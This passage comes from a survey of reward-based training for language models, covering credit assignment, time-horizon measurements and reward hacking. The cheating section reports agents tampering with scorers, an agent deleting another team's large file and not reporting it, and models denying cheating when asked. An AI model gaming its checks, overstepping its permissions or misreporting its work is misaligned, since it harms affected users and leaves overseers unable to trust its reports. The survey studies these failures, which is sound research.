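Jayadas and colleagues trained the model three times with each reward, using different random seeds. Every time, the exact-match reward did worst over equal amounts of training, even when they measured performance by exact matches. A small model rarely gets an answer exactly right, so many groups of five attempts earn no reward at all. Partial credit can distinguish a near miss from a wild guess. The best run, which rewarded words shared with the correct answer, averaged 35.2% exact matches on seven sets of questions, up from 9.2% before training.

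That result may not carry over to larger models. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of agents with 3 billion parameters or more in which the reward for shared words did worse than exact match, because the agents stopped giving final answers. After a penalty fixed this problem, the reward for shared words did better.

### Learning from written criticism

Written criticism can contain much more information than a score. If a program crashes, for example, the error message may include the location of the faulty line. Zhang describes several methods that use language models as critics. In CAPO, the model being trained also writes a critique of each step of its own solution, and the method converts each critique into a number. This needs no separate reward model or extra continuations, but a model may overrate its own steps, and the conversion discards most of what the critique contained.

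Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, keep the text. Their method has the model read the feedback on a failed attempt and then recalculates the probability of every token in that attempt. The model with the feedback acts as a teacher for the same model without it. The signal for each token is roughly

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{feedback})}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

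where $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the text before it. Suppose a loop runs one step too far because the model wrote "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The model originally gave that choice a probability of 60%. After reading the error message, it gives it 5%, so the signal is about −2.5. Tokens that had nothing to do with the crash keep nearly the same probability and get a signal close to 0.

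Hübotter and colleagues report that models trained with this method learn faster and reach higher final accuracy than models trained with a single reward, on science questions, tool use and competitive programming. When a task gives no written feedback, the method can show the model one of its own successful attempts instead. The method depends on the model's ability to work out from the feedback what went wrong, which a weak model may not be able to do.

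### One wrong call among fifty turns

An agent that uses tools works in turns. In each turn it writes something, such as a search query or a command, and gets a response. In one set-up that Zhang cites, agents fixing bugs in real software took an average of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

Suppose an agent takes 50 turns, searches the wrong folder in turn 3 and fails. GRPO penalises all 50 turns equally, including the 49 sensible ones. Comparing many attempts identifies the bad turn only slowly. If a researcher tests each turn for a link with success and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each turn, about two or three of the 49 harmless turns will seem to matter by chance. Attempts also soon diverge, so turn 20 of one may have nothing in common with turn 20 of another.

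It can also be hard to judge a turn when it happens. Nobody knows whether a search query is good until they see the results, and a note an agent saves in turn 5 may not be useful until turn 25. A step that looks bad afterwards may have been the best choice given what the agent knew. Trying alternatives is slow because restarting a test computer can take seconds or minutes.

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that agents that learn from one reward per attempt can fall into an "echo trap", in which they repeat the same safe phrases and actions. Equal credit makes this easy because a habit that appears in a few successful attempts gets as much credit as the moves that led to the success. As the attempts become more alike, so do their rewards, which leaves GRPO with smaller differences to learn from. The researchers reduced the problem partly by training on the tasks where the agent's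 results varied most. Zhang treats the echo trap as a failure seen in one study rather than a general law.

ArCHer (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) splits long tasks into two levels. At the upper level, a network learns the value of each complete turn by temporal-difference learning and can reuse records of old attempts. At the lower level, the language model learns which tokens to write, with the value of the turn as its reward. A 50-turn attempt then has 50 upper-level decisions instead of tens of thousands. On games such as Twenty Questions and on a simulated shopping site, ArCHer needed about a hundredth as many attempts as methods that learn only from fresh ones. Much of that saving comes from reusing old attempts, so finer credit accounts for only part of it. ArCHer also depends on a learned value network, which did poorly in the VinePPO tests.

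GiGPO (Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses no value network. When several attempts at a task pass through the same situation, such as the same room in a text game, it compares what the agent did there and what followed in each attempt. It beat GRPO by more than 12 points on household tasks in a text game and by more than 9 on the shopping site. The method suits small environments where agents often return to the same situations. On the open web, it has fewer repeated situations to compare.

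Other methods assign credit after the attempt is over. C3, from 2026, estimates what would have happened without a turn:

$$c_t=R-\hat R_{-t}$$

Here $R$ is the actual reward and $\hat R_{-t}$ is the estimated reward if a default action had replaced turn $t$. If a successful attempt had an estimated 90% chance of succeeding without turn 12, that turn gets a credit of 0.1. If the estimate for turn 3 is 30%, turn 3 gets 0.7. HCAPO, also from 2026, has a language model read the finished attempt and write alternatives to each turn. SWEET-RL trains a critic that can see the correct answer, which is hidden from the agent.

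Hindsight makes mistakes easier to spot, but most of these methods never try alternative actions. A language model only predicts what those actions would have led to, and if it is told that an attempt succeeded, it may rate lucky actions as good decisions. Zhang recommends checking the estimates against a sample of turns replayed in the real environment.

### Why the published scores cannot be ranked

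Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. Of these, 56 propose a way of assigning credit: 21 for reasoning, 31 for agents or for both, and 4 for groups of agents. The survey also includes an audit of the full text of 42 of the 56, which were not a random sample. The audit found that

- 40 compared their method with one that gives a single reward to the whole attempt
- 39 tested what happened when they removed or changed the credit method
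- 19 fully matched the model, data and budget in their comparisons, and 21 did so only partly
- 21 gave a figure for the extra computing that the credit method needed
- 10 repeated the training to see how much results vary, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty at all.

The missing compute budgets matter because finer credit often takes more computing. If a method samples 50 extra answers' worth of text for every answer it scores, a fair comparison would also give GRPO 50 extra answers for each one. Zhang found no systematic study of when finer credit is the better use of a fixed compute budget, but expects it to be more worthwhile on longer tasks.

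Readers also can't rank the methods by their reported gains. The papers use different models, tests and amounts of training, and a gain depends heavily on the starting score, as Liu and colleagues found with a small Qwen model. Zhang removed a list of reported gains from an earlier version of the survey for this reason. Still, most of the methods beat the baselines in their own papers, which is useful evidence that finer credit can help.

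### Whether finer credit changes what a model learns

If a method only divides up the final reward more accurately, the best possible policy should stay the same and training should reach it sooner. Results from PURE and CARL fit this. PURE took 30% as many steps to match the performance of training on final answers. CARL, a method for agents, matched full training with 72% fewer updates by updating the model only at turns where its choice of action was uncertain.

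The clearest test comes from robotics. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, started with robots that earned a reward only for completing a task. They then added a reward at every step for doing what was more common in successful attempts than in failures:

$$r_t=r^{\text{out}}_t+\lambda\,\text{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{w^+_t}{w^-_t}\right)$$

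Here $r^{\text{out}}_t$ is the original reward, $w^+_t$ and $w^-_t$ are the shares of successful and failed attempts that had the same situation and action at that step, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. Clipping limits the size of that term. If a movement appears in 30% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm of the ratio is about +1.1. In practice a network estimates the ratio, because a robot never sees exactly the same situation twice.

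Tsao and colleagues prove that when actions have predictable results, any policy that is best under the new reward is also best under the old one. The extra reward made a large general-purpose robot model learn about twice as fast on four simulated tasks. It made a bigger difference on a real robot arm, which learned to put a toy corn cob in a pot and to open a drawer, succeeding more than 80% of the time. With only the reward for completion, the arm did not improve at either task in the time available.

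Both rewards favoured the same behaviour, but only one led the arm to it before the experiment ended. A language model that fails every attempt at a hard problem can likewise finish training without learning to solve it. In practice, a difference in learning speed can determine whether a system learns a task at all.

A signal about steps can also change the goal itself when it contains information that the final reward lacks. The marks in Uesato and colleagues' experiments and the check on written reasoning in Zhu and colleagues' stories could distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, which no way of dividing a final reward can do. The extra information can also mislead, as it did when Agrawal and colleagues' model learned to write neatly numbered steps that led to wrong answers.

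## What is seen in deployed models trained with rewards

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, can do much more than the small models in most published experiments, but they are worse evidence about where abilities come from. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, OpenAI credits years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Developers also mix imitation with several kinds of reward, as DeepSeek did for R1. Outsiders cannot remove parts of a commercial model's training and see what it loses, as Stooke and colleagues could with the XLand agent, so they cannot trace any of its abilities to the rewards alone.

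Even evaluators invited by a company may be unable to publish what they learn. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

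Observing deployed models can still show what is possible, because if a model can do something, some combination of prediction, imitation and rewards is enough to produce that ability. It can also show what goes wrong when a model trained this way is given a flawed test.

### Tasks with answers a program can check

METR measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the model should succeed half the time. In its simplest form, the curve behind this measure is

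$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the time an expert needs, $h$ is the model's horizon and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $b$ is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks and 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report, finds that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

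The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to include this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if every human time were off by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

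Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

It is hard to say how much of this growth came from rewards. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024. It reported no very large jumps, although developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning by then. The doubling time is now 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Progress has sped up while developers have used more reinforcement learning, as one would expect if rewards help, but over the same period they also trained larger models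 and began to use AI in their own research.

The most striking results are in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, after helping to solve long-open problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*), but objected that it did not properly credit the earlier human work on which it rests. The system therefore proved something new by building on a large body of human writing.

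### Work that people have to judge

Results are weaker where a program cannot check the answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch applies to its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

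In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a serious weakness in training as well as in use, because a model that cannot recognise better work is a poor source of rewards for itself or another model.

In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, but drew a chart with far too much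 information in it.

The two leading models met 65% of the requirements in that round, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. Epoch had also dropped making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

METR's November tests also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well.

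Tasks inside AI companies may be harder still than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths projected from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam's benchmark figures are estimated from another index, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

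### Whether ability follows the checker

Models do best where a program can check the work, and there are at least three possible reasons. Developers can use the check as a reward. They can also use it to measure progress and find problems. And people have published a huge number of worked solutions in mathematics and programming, so a base model starts out with a good deal of relevant knowledge.

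An analysis by Epoch AI helps a little to separate these. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted with reinforcement learning. Progress had not sped up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training with rewards had neglected that kind of task. WeirdML is also scored automatically, so checkable answers seem to help mainly when developers train on that kind of task. The evidence is thin, though, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the speed-up on the other measures.

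Models' relative performance also differs between subjects with checkable answers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Both companies can check answers in both subjects, so the difference must come from something else, such as the choice of training tasks or pre-training text.

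Training with rewards is nearly as hard when results take a long time to check as when they cannot be checked at all. R1-Zero learned from millions of scored answers, but no developer can collect millions of results if the only test of a research plan is whether it has produced anything useful a year later. People or learned reward models have to judge the plan in advance, which is the practice Silver and Sutton wanted to replace with rewards measured in the world.

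Models have improved on hard-to-score tasks, so a program that checks answers isn't strictly necessary for progress. Some of the improvement may carry over from training on tasks with checkable answers, just as training on mathematics improved conversation in Yin and colleagues' experiments. Some may come from learned reward models or better pre-training. METR's results cannot separate these causes.

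### How often models cheat

Reward hacking is common in current models, but how often it happens varies greatly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. It covers 20 models and averages over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds results for several other models.

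| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

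The low rates are encouraging, but a company may run an agent thousands of times. If real tasks offered as many opportunities to cheat as Gray Swan's do, an agent with a 0.8% cheating rate would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

Other tests found cheating more widely. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A year earlier, *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) had reported many cases of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5. These results are consistent with Gray Swan's, because a model counts as cheating even if it cheats in only one run out of a hundred, and a difficult security task may make cheating more likely.

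### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a model trained with rewards wants reward. A policy gradient method uses reward only to strengthen whatever inside the network led to a successful action. This does not require the network to represent reward, let alone pursue it.

The building with three forks shows how this can happen. After enough training, the player goes left at the first fork almost every time, even if someone then moves all the prizes to the right wing. The policy consists of three numbers, one for each fork, and none of them represents a prize. Reward produced the habit of going left without giving the player the goal of finding prizes, and only more training would change it.

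A language model is trained on text about rewards, tests and scoring programs, so it can represent them, and training with rewards could reinforce reasoning about them. Turner claims that this reinforcement is not automatic, because it depends on what the model did in training and which of those actions earned reward. A model that never tampers with a scorer in training gets no reinforcement for tampering, however much reward tampering would have earned. Turner's argument is weaker for systems that choose actions by predicting their rewards, because those systems have a built-in representation of reward.

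The 2021 hypothesis is about an agent that maximises reward. If Turner is right, training need not produce such an agent, even when it works well. It would instead produce an agent with habits and aims that earned reward in the past, and in a new situation that agent may do something quite different from maximising reward.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed chiefly to want to learn how it was scored. This looks very much like pursuing the score itself, which would count against Turner's account. But Turner's account would also predict this behaviour if learning about the scorer had often helped earlier versions of the model earn reward. To tell whether the behaviour is a habit or a goal, researchers would need to see what the model does when learning about the scorer no longer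 brings a higher score.

The conditions under which training reinforces cheating are easy to state. Suppose a model solves a task honestly with probability $q$, while a certain trick fools the scorer 90% of the time. If the developer catches a share $d$ of the tricks and gives them no reward, the trick earns more on average whenever

$$0.9\,(1-d) > q$$

If the model can solve only 30% of the tasks honestly, the developer has to catch more than two thirds of its attempts to cheat before honest work earns more reward. If it can solve 80%, catching a little over 11% is enough. This may be one reason some of the most capable models have low rates of cheating, although their developers may also have worked harder to prevent it. Honest attempts usually fail on problems at the edge of a model's ability, so cheating has its greatest advantage on the problems that are most useful for training.

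When a developer stops rewarding the tricks it detects, training still reinforces any that go undetected. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that a model has become more honest, or that it cheats in ways that are harder to notice.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has a similar worry. Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that models are rewarded in training for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

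This is compatible with Turner's argument, since a model can learn to game its grading through the process Turner describes. Turner emphasises that the details of training determine what a model learns to pursue, and Gray Swan's wide spread of results suggests that those details matter a good deal, which gives developers some reason for hope. Christiano warns of a pressure that exists wherever the grader makes mistakes, which in practice is nearly everywhere.

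How far cheating spreads to other behaviour is therefore important. InternetUA reports that in an Anthropic study from August 2026, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This supports Christiano's concern because it suggests that training can reinforce something more general than one trick. But it falls far short of establishing that a takeover will happen within three years. That forecast depends on how capable models become and how well people can control them, and cheating rates don't measure either of these.

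### What cheating says about simple rewards

One can take cheating as evidence that the reward was too simple. For example, the amount of free space in a shared storage area is a single number that leaves out the other team's need for its file. Vamplew and colleagues argue for separate scores because of gaps like this, but a model can exploit extra scores too, as one did with Agrawal and colleagues' step scores.

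Cheating can also be taken as evidence of how capable reward training makes a model. To tamper with a scoring program, an agent has to find it, work out what it measures and change the result without breaking anything that would reveal the tampering. Nobody needs to reward those skills separately. Like the box-riding in hide-and-seek, this fits Silver and colleagues' hypothesis.

That interpretation fits some cheats much better than others. Deleting a large file, for example, takes little intelligence. The models that cheat most also do not seem to be the most capable. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as the newer Gemini 4 Neon, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, had the lowest rate. The difficulty of a successful cheat is better evidence of ability than the number of cheats.

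The two interpretations can both be right, because one is about whether the reward expressed the goal and the other is about what abilities a high reward requires. A reward for passing tests might produce an excellent programmer and still fail to express what users want from a program. A better programmer can also find more flaws in the tests. In January 2026, METR revised the tasks it uses in its measurements, and changed or removed some because they were too easy to reward-hack.
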